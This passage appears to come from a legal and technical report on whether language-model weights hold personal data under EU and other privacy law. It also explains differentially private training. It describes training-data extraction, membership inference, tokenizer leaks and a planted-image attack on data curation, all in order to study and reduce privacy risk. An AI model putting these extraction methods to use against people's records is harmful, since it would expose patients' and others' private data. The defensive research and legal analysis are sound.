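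Nolte and colleagues give four replies:

- The format of information is irrelevant. Nobody can read a JPEG file's raw data, but a photograph stored in it is still personal data.
- Nobody can type a person's name into a statistical report and get an answer about them.
- Data can be personal even if it is incomplete or partly wrong. A blurred photograph may still identify someone.
- Researchers can edit facts about people by editing weights, so the weights must hold those facts.

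For the last point, they altered GPT-J 6B, an open language model, so that it completed "The last name of the president of the USA is" with "Macron" instead of "Trump". Its answer to an unrelated prompt about the Eiffel Tower stayed the same.

The token argument also proves too much. A discharge letter on paper consists of letters of the alphabet, none of which relates to anybody. What makes it a record about Mia Müller is their order, and in a language model the weights determine the order. The probability that a model with weights w continues a prompt x with the tokens t₁ to tₙ is

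$$\Pr_w(t_1,\dots,t_n \mid x) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} \Pr_w(t_i \mid x, t_1, \dots, t_{i-1})$$

Each factor depends on all the preceding text, up to the model's context limit, not just the previous token. In German, "ller" often follows "Mü". But suppose x is the opening of a discharge letter with Mia Müller's name and date of birth, and the model gives a 95% probability to each of the four tokens that spell her rare disease. It will then name the disease about 81% of the time. If a model trained in the same way without her records almost never does so, the information must be in the weights, because the two models differ only in their weights.

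This disproves the claim that a language model can never store personal data, but not the narrower claim that, for many people in the training data, no prompt would bring out anything specific to them. Whether that holds for everyone in a given model's training data is an empirical question, which the EDPB left to case-by-case assessment.

Nolte and colleagues sometimes overreach in the other direction, suggesting that even weights linked to frequent phrases may be personal data. That would cover nearly any language model, whether or not anyone could learn something about a person from it. Their point about names is also weaker than it looks, because a model will often answer a question about someone who does not appear in its training data.

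### How much effort an attacker may need

The Hamburg Commissioner also makes a fallback argument based on *Breyer*, under which a means of identification counts only if it is lawful and doesn't take disproportionate time, money or labour. The Commissioner argues that extraction attacks generally take too much of all three. A model can produce plausible text that matches the training data by coincidence, and to rule this out the attacker needs the training data, which developers rarely publish in full. One research team reported an attack that cost $200, but the Commissioner replies that this figure covers the queries and leaves out the expertise and the comparison with nine terabytes of text. Developers also patch the weaknesses that researchers find, and deliberately bypassing the patches may be a crime in Germany.

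This describes the difficulty reasonably well for a stranger using a commercial chatbot, but poorly for the hospital, which has both the weights and the letters and can check a suspected match in seconds. The hospital also fine-tunes its model, and the Commissioner accepts that fine-tuned models sometimes reproduce training data. If the hospital publishes the weights, attackers can run their own copies without breaking into anything, so a law against bypassing security would be harder to apply.

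The Swiss law firm Vischer takes a middle position in *Language models with and without personal data* (2024). Under its approach, whether weights are personal data depends on what the people who write the prompts and see the answers are reasonably likely to do. The same weights can therefore be personal data for the clinic that treats Bob but not for a software company that has never heard of him. This fits the Court's later judgment in *EDPS v SRB* better than Hamburg's categorical answer does.

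### The copyright parallel

Two courts disagreed in late 2025 on a similar question about copyrighted works. In *Getty Images v Stability AI*, the High Court in London held that the finished version of Stable Diffusion, an image generator, does not store or reproduce any of the works it was trained on. In *GEMA v OpenAI*, a Munich court held that memorised song lyrics are physically fixed in a model's parameters, because users can extract them with prompts. Hacker noted in March 2026 that no appeal court had yet confirmed the Munich ruling and that the Court of Justice might address the issue in a pending case, *Like Company v Google*.

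The Munich reasoning weakens the argument that a model can't contain text because it holds only numbers. But neither ruling decides the data-protection question, because copyright protects an author's expression and a court therefore looks for a recognisable copy. The GDPR protects information, and a model can reveal Bob's biopsy even in words that appear in no letter.

### Positions in Germany, California, Britain and Ireland

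Hamburg's view did not prevail even among German regulators. In October 2024, Baden-Wuerttemberg's data protection authority noted that numbers used to code data may identify a person, and it told providers to assess whether outsiders could obtain personal data as output (A&O Shearman, *Baden-Wuerttemberg DPA updates guidance on processing personal data in relation to AI*). Germany's federal commissioner, the BfDI (2025), said in a press release that language models can reproduce personal information from their training data verbatim.

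Bloomberg Law's *Personal Info in AI Models Threatens Split in US, EU Approach* (2024) presented Hamburg's finding as part of an international debate. A month later, California took the opposite position with Assembly Bill 1008, which amended the state's consumer privacy act so that personal information can exist in "abstract digital formats", such as compressed files, encrypted files and AI systems capable of outputting personal information. The amendment took effect in January 2025.

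This rules out the argument from format. The wording covers systems based on what they can output, regardless of how hard the information is to get. Read literally, it might even cover a system that invents statements about people. The act is narrower in another respect, because it exempts publicly available information, which must account for much of what a model trained on web pages retains about anyone. The GDPR has no such general exemption.

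In Britain, the Information Commission, formerly the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), published expectations for developers of generative models on 8 October 2026. They cover five topics, which Jameson lists in *Mind the gap* as "models and personal data", transparency, lawful basis, people's rights and sensitive data. Jameson finds the British and EU approaches broadly aligned. Ten developers have changed their practices or promised to, Privacy Laws & Business reported in *ICO makes ten leading AI companies change course*. Anthropic, for example, now explains to people who don't use its products why it processes their data at each stage of development. The regulator also admitted that current training practices "present technical challenges" for compliance with UK law, and said it was raising the limits of the law with the government.

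Ireland's Data Protection Commission, which supervises several of the largest technology companies, published *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* in September 2026. The report covers the Commission's supervision of AI from 2021 to 2025 and groups its observations under transparency, legal basis, the right to object, data minimisation, children and automated decisions. A regulator can enforce most of these duties against a developer without deciding whether the weights are personal data, because collecting people's data and training on it is processing either way, as Hamburg agrees.

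The Commission's November 2025 proposal to amend the EU definition of personal data, which the member states do not support, could have shifted the argument about published weights. Under the proposal, information would not become personal data for its holder merely because a later recipient could identify someone. A hospital that could not extract anything itself could then have argued that its weights were anonymous in its own hands, even if a journalist who downloaded them could find Bob. Lawgent's *Douwe Korff om träningsdata till AI och EU-rätten* (2026) summarises an October 2026 paper in which Korff, an emeritus professor of international law, welcomes the withdrawal of this change but warns that attempts to revive it continue. Korff believes the change would fundamentally undermine data protection in the EU.

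### False statements and leaks that look like noise

In March 2025, the campaign group noyb filed a complaint with the Norwegian regulator on behalf of a man who had asked ChatGPT who he was. ChatGPT answered that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to murder the third, and been sentenced to 21 years in prison. The crimes were invented, but the number and sex of his children and the name of his home town were correct.

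The murder story is legally personal data about him because it names him and makes a claim about his life. The GDPR's requirement that personal data be accurate would make no sense if false statements fell outside the definition. *Generative AI and data protection* describes an earlier noyb complaint, filed in Austria in April 2024, about incorrect information on a person that OpenAI did not correct. Hacker would ignore trivial errors, such as a wrong date of birth in a casual text, unless the context makes them matter, as on an application for an identity card, but a false accusation of child murder is serious in any context.

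A model trained without any data about this man might well have produced the same story. Given an unfamiliar Norwegian name, a model can produce text that resembles a news report, and crime is a common reason for private people to appear in the news. If that happened here, the story reveals nothing about the training data, and the weights need not contain anything about him.

The correct details are harder to judge. Suppose a model trained without his data would name the right town one time in 20 and give him three sons one time in 50. If the two guesses are independent, that model would get both right one time in 1,000, so a chatbot that does so looks like it has learned about him. But if 100,000 people ask a chatbot about themselves and receive invented biographies, about 100 of them will find two such details correct by chance, and they are more likely than the rest to complain. One striking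 answer therefore can't settle whether the model learned about him, though retraining it without his data could.

A false statement can also depend on someone's data. Suppose a court reporter's name appears on hundreds of articles about murder trials, and a model trained on them describes the reporter as a murderer. Without those articles, nothing in the training data would have connected the reporter to murder.

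Conversely, a real leak may be unreadable. Suppose the clinic feeds Bob's discharge letter to the hospital's model and records the probability that the model gave to each token. The probabilities average 0.62, compared with 0.40 to 0.45 for models trained without the letter. Bob's name does not appear in these numbers, but the higher average strongly suggests that the hospital trained its model on his letter. Veale and colleagues argue that the law covers this kind of leak too, because in *Nowak*, a 2017 case on exam answers, the Court read "any information" broadly enough to include the fact that someone is in a training set.

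A regulator who judges weights by reading a model's answers will therefore sometimes mistake invented details for evidence of stored personal data, and sometimes miss personal data that the weights can release. The Norwegian man can complain about the answer itself, since even the Hamburg Commissioner holds that people can demand the correction or erasure of output. The status of the weights matters when someone wants to know what information a model retains about them, or wants that information removed.

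### Access, correction and erasure

If the hospital's weights are personal data, Bob can ask what they contain about him. He is unlikely to get the weights themselves, because they may expose other patients. Nolte and colleagues suggest that the hospital could prompt the model about him, or use prompts that he proposes, and report the information that appears consistently in its answers. It would have to warn him that the search is incomplete and that some answers may be invented. If it still has his letters, it can also tell him which answers match them.

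Veale and colleagues see more value in the right to know where data came from and who received it. A company that obtains the hospital's model cannot contact thousands of patients, and the GDPR excuses it from individual notices that would take disproportionate effort. It must then protect people in some other way, such as by publishing the information. Companies might therefore have to disclose publicly which models that leak personal data they had acquired and from whom, which would let outsiders trace how models pass between organizations.

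Correcting false information in a model is difficult. In the GPT-J experiment, the edited model still answered "Trump" when the researchers asked about the president in different words. If the model invented a false statement, there may be no wrong entry in the weights to correct, and the practical remedy is to filter the output. But a filter that stops ChatGPT from calling a man a murderer has to recognise his name, so OpenAI has to store data about him to block the false claim.

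To erase Bob's data from the weights, the hospital can train again without his records or try to alter the existing weights, which is known as unlearning. Nolte and colleagues note that the energy alone for training a large language model can cost several million dollars, though repeating the hospital's fine-tuning would cost far less. In a consultation by the ICO, the British regulator, titled *Engineering individual rights into generative AI models*, developers mostly argued that retraining was impractical and that output filters should deal with erasure. Civil society groups argued that if developers can't honour people's rights, their models are unlawful and they must retrain them.

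The Commission's proposal of November 2025 tends to favour developers. Under its Recital 33, if removing memorised sensitive data would mean re-engineering a model, the controller should instead prevent the data from being disclosed or used to produce outputs. Hacker objects that this seems to displace the rights to erasure and correction, and that a change this large belongs in an article, since recitals are not binding. Hacker adds that the proposal would allow developers to train on sensitive data but does not clearly give them a legal ground for keeping a model that has memorised it.

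Under the right to object, a single patient's objection could in theory block every use of the model, because each query draws on the weights as a whole and not on one person's record. Veale and colleagues consider this a possible reading of the law but probably a disproportionate one.

### Duties on those who download weights

The Hamburg Commissioner holds that data-protection law doesn't regulate a company's storage of a language model on its server. The company's duties begin when it processes prompts and answers, and unlawful training by someone else doesn't make its use of the model unlawful. Nolte and colleagues disagree, concluding that if people can extract personal data from a model, then uploading, downloading, storing and fine-tuning it are all processing, and each needs a legal basis. On this view, a hobbyist or start-up that downloaded the hospital's model would also struggle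 to find the exemption required for processing health data.

If the hospital shares such a model without a legal basis and somebody extracts patients' data, Veale and colleagues would probably treat this as a data breach and a violation of the duty to keep data secure. The most serious GDPR infringements carry fines of up to €20 million or, for a company, 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Nolte and colleagues count at least 35 data-protection fines against universities and mention cases in which regulators penalised individual researchers.

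Under the Court's relative approach, model weights are not personal data for a recipient that has no realistic means of identifying any patient. But a recipient can't easily tell whether it has such means, because that depends on what the model has memorised, and only the hospital has the letters needed to check.

Erasure is hardest to carry out once the weights are public. Article 19 of the GDPR requires a controller that erases someone's data to inform everyone who received it, unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. A public download page rarely records who downloaded the weights, and those recipients may have passed on copies or their own fine-tuned versions.

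## Training with differential privacy

A hospital can't recall weights that strangers have already downloaded, so it has to protect its patients before it publishes. It can add noise to a finished diabetes count because one patient changes the count by at most 1. But nobody has a useful limit on how far one patient's letters can move the finished weights of a large network, and Abadi, McMahan and colleagues (2016) point out in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* that noise sized for the worst case would make the model useless. They add noise during training instead, because one example's influence on a single step is easy to limit. Their method is called differentially private stochastic gradient descent, or DP-SGD.

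### One step of DP-SGD

In ordinary training, a program computes a gradient, which is a list of numbers, one per weight, showing how the model's error would change if each weight rose slightly. It averages the gradients over a batch of examples and moves the weights a little in the opposite direction. A step of DP-SGD goes as follows:

1. Put each of the N training examples into the batch with probability q = L/N, so that the batch contains L examples on average.
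2. Compute the gradient gᵢ of each example separately.
3. Measure the length of each gradient. If it exceeds a fixed limit C, scale the gradient down to length C. This is called clipping.
4. Add up the clipped gradients, add Gaussian (bell-curve) noise with standard deviation σC to each coordinate, and divide by L.
5. Move the weights w against the result, by an amount that depends on the learning rate η.

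As a formula, with B for the batch and I for the identity matrix, the update is

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \frac{\eta}{L}\left(\sum_{i \in B} g_i \cdot \min\left(1, \frac{C}{\lVert g_i \rVert}\right) + \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 C^2 I)\right)$$

Suppose a model has only two weights, currently 1.00 and 2.00, and the hospital uses C = 1, σ = 1, L = 4 and η = 0.5. Bob's letter is unusual, so it has a much larger gradient than the other three letters in the batch.

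| Letter | Gradient | Length | After clipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bob's | (3.0, 4.0) | 5.00 | (0.6, 0.8) |
| Carol's | (0.3, −0.4) | 0.50 | (0.3, −0.4) |
| Neil's | (0.5, 0.2) | 0.54 | (0.5, 0.2) |
| Mia's | (−0.2, 0.6) | 0.63 | (−0.2, 0.6) |

The clipped gradients add up to (1.2, 1.2). If the random noise is (−0.8, 0.4), the noisy total is (0.4, 1.6). Dividing by 4 gives (0.1, 0.4), and the weights move to 0.95 and 1.80.

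An outsider who knows the other three letters and sees the weights before and after the step can work out the noisy total, but not how much of it is noise. The other letters contribute (0.6, 0.4), so the noise must have been (−0.8, 0.4) if Bob's letter was in the batch and (−0.2, 1.2) if it wasn't. Gaussian noise is about 1.4 times as likely to take the first value as the second, so the outsider's odds that Bob's letter was in the batch rise by a factor of about 1.4. With the same noise but no clipping, the odds would have risen by a factor of about 120,000.

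### The meaning of δ and the total cost

Gaussian noise can take any value, and on rare occasions it takes one that would be far more likely with Bob's letter than without it. No finite ε covers every such case, so the definition for DP-SGD has an extra term, δ (delta):

$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon} \cdot \Pr[M(D') \in S] + \delta$$

Ji, Lipton and Elkan (2014), in *Differential Privacy and Machine Learning*, explain why δ must be tiny. A mechanism that publishes each person's record in full with probability δ, and otherwise withholds it, satisfies the definition with ε = 0. With 100,000 patients and δ = 0.001, it would publish about 100 complete records. The usual rule is therefore that δ should be well below 1/N, where N is the number of records. With Gaussian noise, the failures are usually much less drastic, because most of the outcomes that δ covers exceed the ε limit only slightly.

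Each training step uses the data again, so the privacy loss accumulates. Sampling a random batch for each step reduces the loss from that step, because the outsider doesn't know whether Bob's letter was in the batch. The evidence from different steps also partly cancels, since some of it points to Bob's letter having been used and some points the other way, so the total ε grows roughly with the square root of the number of steps.

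Abadi and colleagues developed the moments accountant, a way of calculating the total privacy loss that tracks how the evidence from each step is distributed instead of recording only a worst case. In their example, each batch contains 1% of the data on average, σ is 4, δ is 0.00001 and training takes 10,000 steps. The best earlier theorem gave ε = 9.34, which would let an outsider's odds rise by a factor of about 11,000. Because its proof is tighter, the moments accountant gave ε = 1.26, or a factor of 3.5, for the same training and noise.

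### How every answer inherits the guarantee

A model cannot count as an independent mechanism if its weights came from people's data. DP-SGD solves this problem. If the hospital fixes C, σ and the other settings before anyone looks at the letters, the training process is independent in the sense that Cohen and colleagues require. The weights are the output of that process, and the with-and-without comparison applies to them with a known ε and δ. Every answer the model gives is post-processing of the weights, so it has at least the same protection, including against attacks that nobody has invented yet.

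Abadi and colleagues assume an attacker who has the weights, knows the training algorithm and may control all the other training examples. Publishing the training code therefore doesn't weaken Bob's protection, so the method also passes the transparency test.

A single step seems to break the independence assumption, because at step 500 the program computes gradients using weights shaped by 499 earlier batches. The privacy accounting still holds because those weights are themselves protected outputs, and the total already includes their privacy loss. For the same reason, the hospital could choose a second statistic after seeing its noisy diabetes count. Only the full training procedure has to be independent of the data.

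The guarantee does not cover answers that the model produces by retrieving the original data. If the hospital lets its model look up old letters in the patient database while drafting new ones, the model can copy Bob's biopsy result from his file. The guarantee also does not cover settings that engineers tuned on the letters, or starting weights from earlier training, unless the privacy accounting includes them.

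### One sequence or one person

The guarantee protects one unit of data, which is often much less than all of a person's data. In September 2025, Google released VaultGemma, a language model with 1 billion weights that it trained from scratch with DP-SGD. Google's technical report, *VaultGemma* (2025), gives a guarantee of ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens, or roughly 750 words. Google packed short documents into one sequence and split long ones across several. The training data could also contain the same document up to seven times, with each repeat counting as a separate unit.

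Suppose Bob appears in k units. To compare the full dataset D₀ with the dataset Dₖ, which contains none of his units, one can remove them one at a time and apply the definition at each stage:

$$\Pr[M(D_0) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\Pr[M(D_1) \in S] + \delta \le e^{2\varepsilon}\Pr[M(D_2) \in S] + e^{\varepsilon}\delta + \delta \le \dots$$

After k stages, ε has become kε and δ has become

$$\delta_k = \delta\left(1 + e^{\varepsilon} + \dots + e^{(k-1)\varepsilon}\right) = \delta \cdot \frac{e^{k\varepsilon}-1}{e^{\varepsilon}-1}$$

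The following table applies this to VaultGemma's figures. The third column ignores δ.

| Sequences about Bob | ε for Bob | A 50% suspicion can rise to | δ for Bob |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 88% | 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 2 | 4 | 98.2% | 9.2 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 3 | 6 | 99.8% | 6.9 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 7 | 14 | over 99.99% | 0.00002 |
| 13 | 26 | 100% | above 1 |

With 13 sequences, δ is above 1, so the inequality holds whatever the model reveals and the guarantee provides no protection. Seven copies of an article about Bob that fills two sequences would exceed that number. These figures are pessimistic because they use only the two published parameters and make worst-case assumptions throughout. Repeating the accounting for a whole group of sequences could probably prove a tighter limit. But a person who appears in thousands of sequences, such as a prolific blogger, can't expect much protection from a guarantee that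 applies to each sequence separately.

The hospital can do better because it knows which patient each letter belongs to. It can sample patients instead of letters, compute one gradient from all of a patient's letters, and clip that. If Bob has 40 letters, together they can then move the total by no more than C. To get a patient-level ε of 2 from a guarantee for single letters, the hospital would need a letter-level ε of 0.05, which takes far more noise. In the Google blog post *VaultGemma*, Sinha and McKenna (2025) also say that protecting each user is better where data clearly belongs to particular users, but they call the sequence a natural choice for the model's mixed training data. Researchers also use other units, such as the single prompt in *Reward-Driven Learning under Prompt-Level Differential Privacy* (2026). Two models trained with ε = 2 may therefore protect people very differently.

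Even a patient-level guarantee covers only John Smith's own file, although his Huntington's disease may also appear in his sister's letters. If his file and those of five relatives mention it, the number of files, k, is 6, and a patient-level ε of 2 becomes 12 for that fact. Someone who has never written anything online may still appear in a local newspaper, a former partner's posts and a school's website. A per-author guarantee would protect such a person well if only one author had written about them, but the protection would weaken with each additional author.

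To be as broad as the comparison in the EDPB's draft guidelines, a training guarantee would have to cover every passage about each person, which is hardly feasible for trillions of words from the web. The published ε therefore usually limits the effect of a smaller change to the data than the regulator asks about.

### VaultGemma and the accuracy cost

Google trained VaultGemma on 2,048 of its AI chips, in 100,000 steps with about 518,000 sequences per batch. The noise level σ was only 0.61, so the noise was smaller than the largest contribution one sequence could make to a step. Most of the protection came from sampling. The 13 trillion tokens of training data would fill about 12.7 billion sequences, so each sequence had roughly a 1 in 25,000 chance of being in a given batch. δ is slightly more than 1 divided by the estimated number of sequences, whereas Ji and colleagues recommend keeping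 it below that.

Google used such large batches because the noise is the same size however many gradients it is added to, so a larger batch makes the noise smaller relative to the total gradient. Sinha and McKenna mainly advise training a much smaller model with much larger batches than one would without differential privacy. They also found that accepting a higher ε brings diminishing returns unless the developer adds more computing power or data.

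*Towards Hyperparameter Transfer for Differentially Private Optimization* (Wang, Bu and Zhang, 2026) explains part of why larger models are harder to train with differential privacy. Clipping keeps the useful signal at a fixed size, but the noise affects every weight. In the paper's analysis, making each layer four times as wide doubles the noise relative to the signal, and compensating takes a batch twice as large. The paper also shows how to adjust a small trial model so that its best learning rate works for a larger one, which saves much of the work of tuning. The experiments only covered models up to GPT-2, so it is still uncertain how well the method works for today's larger models.

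The technical report compares VaultGemma with Gemma 3 1B, a Google model of the same size trained without differential privacy, and with GPT-2, a 2019 model. Scores are percentages.

| Test | VaultGemma | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 (1.5B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a plausible ending) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| Social IQa (social situations) | 46.2 | 49.3 | not given |
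| TriviaQA (factual questions) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

Google concludes that private training now produces models about as useful as ordinary ones from roughly five years earlier. Some of the gap between VaultGemma and Gemma 3 comes from VaultGemma's use of Gemma 2's data and older training recipe. The large drop on TriviaQA is expected, because the guarantee limits how much a model can learn about a fact that appears in only one sequence. Sinha and McKenna informally interpret this to mean that VaultGemma "essentially does not know" such a fact but can usually learn one that appears in many sequences. Their claim about facts in a single sequence is stronger than the formal guarantee, since an ε of 2 still allows the probability of a particular answer to differ by a factor of 7.4 depending on whether the model was trained on that sequence.

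To test for memorisation, Google gave the model 50 tokens from each of about a million training samples and checked whether it continued with the next 50. VaultGemma never did, even approximately, whereas every Gemma model trained without differential privacy reproduced some text. This is consistent with the guarantee, but Hayes and colleagues' experiments showed that a model that doesn't reproduce a text can still reveal that the text was in its training data.

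No larger successor to VaultGemma seems to have appeared. In September 2026, *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues) still used VaultGemma as its example of a privately pretrained model. Google has also released the software components behind VaultGemma in an open library that other developers can build on, described in Google Research's *Differentially private machine learning at scale with JAX-Privacy*.

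Differential privacy also greatly reduces accuracy in image recognition. On ImageNet, a standard test, the best ordinary models classify about 90% of pictures correctly, while a fully private model with ε = 8 classified 39.2% correctly, according to Cyffers (2025) in *Setting ε is not the Issue in Differential Privacy*.

A model trained with differential privacy may also invent facts instead of omitting them. Ramesh and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-J 6B on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles, including some on AI products that did not exist when the model was first trained. They asked it to write articles on these topics and measured what share of its claims the real articles supported. The share was 32.9% before fine-tuning and 37.7% after fine-tuning without differential privacy. With differential privacy, it was 33.8% at ε = 16 and 31.6% at ε = 8, so at ε = 8 the model had apparently learned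 nothing useful about these topics. The drop from 37.7% to 33.8% was not statistically significant, but human reviewers also found more unsupported claims in the articles from the ε = 16 model.

The private models often scored better than the ordinary one on perplexity, the usual measure of how well a model predicts text, even though they got more facts wrong. A hospital that checked only perplexity would miss these errors. The experiment tested facts that a model has to remember from training, whereas a discharge-letter model gets most of the facts about a patient from the doctor's notes. The hospital might therefore lose less accuracy than these results suggest, but it would still have to test whether the model invents complications.

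### Whether an ε of 2 or 8 means much

For a person whose data fits in one unit, an ε of 2 is a real but modest limit. A 1% suspicion that the person is in the data could rise to about 7%. With an ε of 8, which is common in research on private training, it could rise to 97%.

Cyffers also explains that the share of members a membership inference attack finds can't exceed e^ε times its false positive rate, plus δ. With ε = 2, no attack on the Texas hospital data could have found more than about 0.74% of members at a false positive rate of 0.1%. LiRA found 33.2% at that rate. Any ε below about 5.8 would have ruled out LiRA's result, but an ε of 8 would not.

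Leakage is probably well below these limits in most cases, because they have to hold for an unusually well-informed attacker and the most exposed record. A large ε may also reflect a weak proof, as the moments accountant shows.

Even for that record, an outsider's odds would rarely change by as much as ε allows. Suppose the hospital publishes one figure with Gaussian noise four times as large as any patient's contribution. With δ at 0.00001, ε is about 0.93, so an outsider's odds might rise by a factor of 2.5. But about two times out of three, the figure would multiply them by between 0.8 and 1.3.

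Under known attacks, some models trained without any guarantee appear to leak no more than a guarantee of ε = 2 would allow. Hayes and colleagues' attack was right about 713 of its top 1,000 texts, which would have been possible even with ε = 0.9. For typical web text, private training with ε = 2 may therefore make little difference to what today's attacks can find. It is more valuable for unusual texts, whose risk an average hides, and against attacks that don't exist yet.

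Guessing a fact is also harder than guessing whether someone is in the data, because there are usually more than two possibilities. Cyffers describes a survey that protects people by sometimes replacing their true answer with a random one. For a yes-or-no question, the survey records the truth 75% of the time if ε is about 1.1. If people choose one of 3,790 emojis instead, the survey records the wrong emoji 99.92% of the time at the same ε, and ε must rise to about 9.3 for it to record the right one 75% of the time. Bob has similar protection if an attacker has no idea which of thousands of diseases he has, but loses it if the attacker has narrowed them down to two.

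Cyffers argues that although ε is hard to interpret, this is no reason to prefer methods without it, because privacy risk is hard to estimate under any method. The argument is persuasive when the alternative is a model that has merely withstood a few attacks, but ε = 8 is still not a strong guarantee. A hospital that relies on such a value would need evidence that the actual leakage is much lower than the guarantee allows. Brännvall and colleagues similarly note that developers of large models often choose loose limits because strict ones make the predictions too imprecise, and that attack tests can then show how much leaks in practice.

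Regulators give little help in choosing ε. The EDPB's draft guidelines don't mention differential privacy, though they warn that "noisy data may leak information in unexpected ways". Brännvall and colleagues know of no data-protection authority that has set a value. In Britain, the ICO's *Differential privacy*, a guidance page now under review because of a change in the law, accepts that the technique can make personal information anonymous if the noise is sufficient. It gives no threshold and tells organisations to adjust ε case by case until the remaining risk is remote. It also warns that privacy loss adds up when an organisation releases new results about the same people every year. If the hospital retrains its model annually on the same patients with ε = 2 and publishes each version, the total ε after five years is 10.

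The EDPB's test suggests how small ε might have to be. In the heart-attack example, a model trained without John Smith's data gave him a 12% chance, and an insurer would hardly treat him differently at 13%. Changing a fact in his record amounts to removing one record and adding another, so differential privacy limits the change in the odds to a factor of e^{2ε}. To keep the estimate at about 13%, the hospital would need an ε of about 0.05. An ε of 2 would allow the estimate to reach 88%, even if all the data about him fitted into a single unit.

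## Choices made outside the training run

An ε describes one run of the training program with settings already chosen. The hospital's engineers choose the learning rate, the clipping limit, the letters to include and the starting weights, usually by checking what works best on the letters. Cohen and colleagues accept the training process as the mechanism only if it is independent of the data, and choices made this way can break that condition.

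Let g stand for whatever the engineers did to make these choices. DP-SGD's guarantee treats the choices as fixed, much as the EDPB's draft treats A as fixed. The guarantee therefore limits what the weights reveal given those choices, but not what the choices themselves reveal.

### The full pipeline

A modern model depends on many such choices. The last column of the table gives a rough estimate, in bits, of how much information each can carry. A bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question, so a choice among eight learning rates carries at most three bits.

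| Choice | How one person's data can affect it | What it can carry |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering | The rule for dropping text may depend on what the records contain | A yes or no for every text |
| Tokenizer | A string becomes a token if it is common enough | A list of perhaps 200,000 strings |
| Architecture | Engineers keep the design that scores best | A few bits |
| Learning rate, clipping limit | Engineers keep the values that score best | A few bits |
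| Checkpoint (a copy of the weights saved during training) | Engineers keep the copy that scores best | About seven bits for 100 copies |
| Starting weights | Earlier training may have used texts about the person | Up to billions of numbers |
| Feedback from users | Doctors rate and correct drafts about patients | Whole passages |
| Text from earlier models | An earlier model may repeat its training data | Whole passages |

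What a privacy filter removes can depend on whether a single patient's records are in the data. *Towards the Anonymization of the Language Modeling* (Boutet, Magnana and Sénéchal, 2025) describes a filter that lists names, other direct identifiers and every word that appears in only one patient's records. The model is never trained to predict a listed word. In the paper's tests, this improved privacy and kept the model useful. But suppose that only Bob's and Carol's letters name a certain rare disease. Because two patients share the word, the filter doesn't list it, and the model learns to predict it. Without Bob's letters, the filter would list it. Someone who knows about Carol's disease and sees that the model readily predicts its name can therefore infer that another patient's records mention it.

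Tokenizers carry more information about the training data. The usual algorithm starts with single characters and repeatedly merges the most frequent neighbouring pair into a new token. *Tokenizer Tokens Tell Training Tales* (Jain, Upman and Gowda, 2026) simplifies this to a threshold, where a string becomes a token if it occurs often enough in the training text. Suppose the threshold is 1,000, and a drug's name occurs 980 times in other patients' letters and 30 times in Bob's. The name is then in the vocabulary only because Bob's letters were included.

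Companies publish their tokenizers so that customers can check how many tokens they are paying for. Tong, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Membership Inference Attacks on Tokenizers of Large Language Models*, used a tokenizer's vocabulary to infer which datasets had trained it, with an AUC of 0.771 for a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens. These attacks identify whole datasets and work better on larger ones, so they pose little risk to most individuals. Exceptions include the Reddit user whose data contained "davidjl", a string that is a token in OpenAI's vocabularies. Jain and colleagues found that the evidence comes mainly from rare tokens like this one. Deleting them weakened the attack but did not stop it, because the tokenizer then splits the affected words into fragments that also reveal the training data.

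*Curation Leaks* (Wahdany, Jagielski and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on a pipeline that looks safe because the model never trains on private data. A developer compares a large pool of public images with a small private collection, keeps the public images that resemble it most, and trains only on those. The researchers planted images in the public pool that the developer would select only if a particular private image was in the collection, and gave them odd captions that leave a trace in the trained model. For a private collection of 100 satellite images, the attack identified up to 21.4% of members at a false positive rate of 1%. To save computing, the researchers confirmed once that trained models show such traces, then checked only whether the planted images were selected.

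The risk was very uneven. In a collection of medical images, 98% were not the closest match for any public image, so they had no direct influence on the selection. A different selection method, which averages over the private collection, exposed few people in large collections but many in small ones. A hospital with a small collection, such as a few hundred letters about a rare disease, would have the most reason to look for public data to supplement it.

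Wahdany and colleagues also tried adding noise to the selection. In one test, the attack found 98.4% of members without noise, at a false positive rate of 1%. It found 5.4% when the selection satisfied differential privacy with ε = 100, and 1.1%, about the same as guessing, with ε = 10. These values of ε provide almost no formal guarantee, but the noise made this attack much less effective. *Differentially Private Mixing of Public Datasets Improves Private Learning* (2026) also applies differential privacy to the choice of public data.

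### Where the regress can stop

Counting g as part of the mechanism doesn't fully solve the problem, because someone also chose g, and that choice may depend on personal data. For example, the engineers may have tried only learning rates between 0.1 and 1 because last year's model, trained on many of the same patients, did best in that range. The analysis could count last year's training as part of the mechanism too, but it would then have to account for how the engineers chose the range for that model, and so on.

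The regress ends at an instruction that would have been the same whatever any patient's record contained. The instruction can be a poor one. If the engineers fix an unsuitable range of learning rates before they see the letters, the model will perform badly, but the range will reveal nothing about Bob. The engineers can also use general knowledge, such as a rule of thumb from published experiments on other people's data.

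The hospital can arrive at such an instruction by including the choice in its privacy accounting, by using other people's data to make the choice, or by making every choice before it opens the files. Failing that, it can try to show that the instruction's remaining dependence on the files is too small to matter.

### Paying for the choice

Papernot and Steinke (2021), in *Hyperparameter Tuning with Renyi Differential Privacy*, use an artificial example to show how a single setting can reveal whether particular records were in the training data. They trained a simple classifier on 40 points, with a setting, α, that controlled how heavily training penalised points on the wrong side of the boundary. On these points, raising α made the classifier less accurate. When they added eight identical outliers, accuracy peaked at around α = 8. An outsider who learns that the developer chose 8 can therefore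 infer that the outliers were in the data, even if the developer used differential privacy for the final training run. Because the effect took eight identical outliers, one ordinary patient's record would rarely change a setting so visibly.

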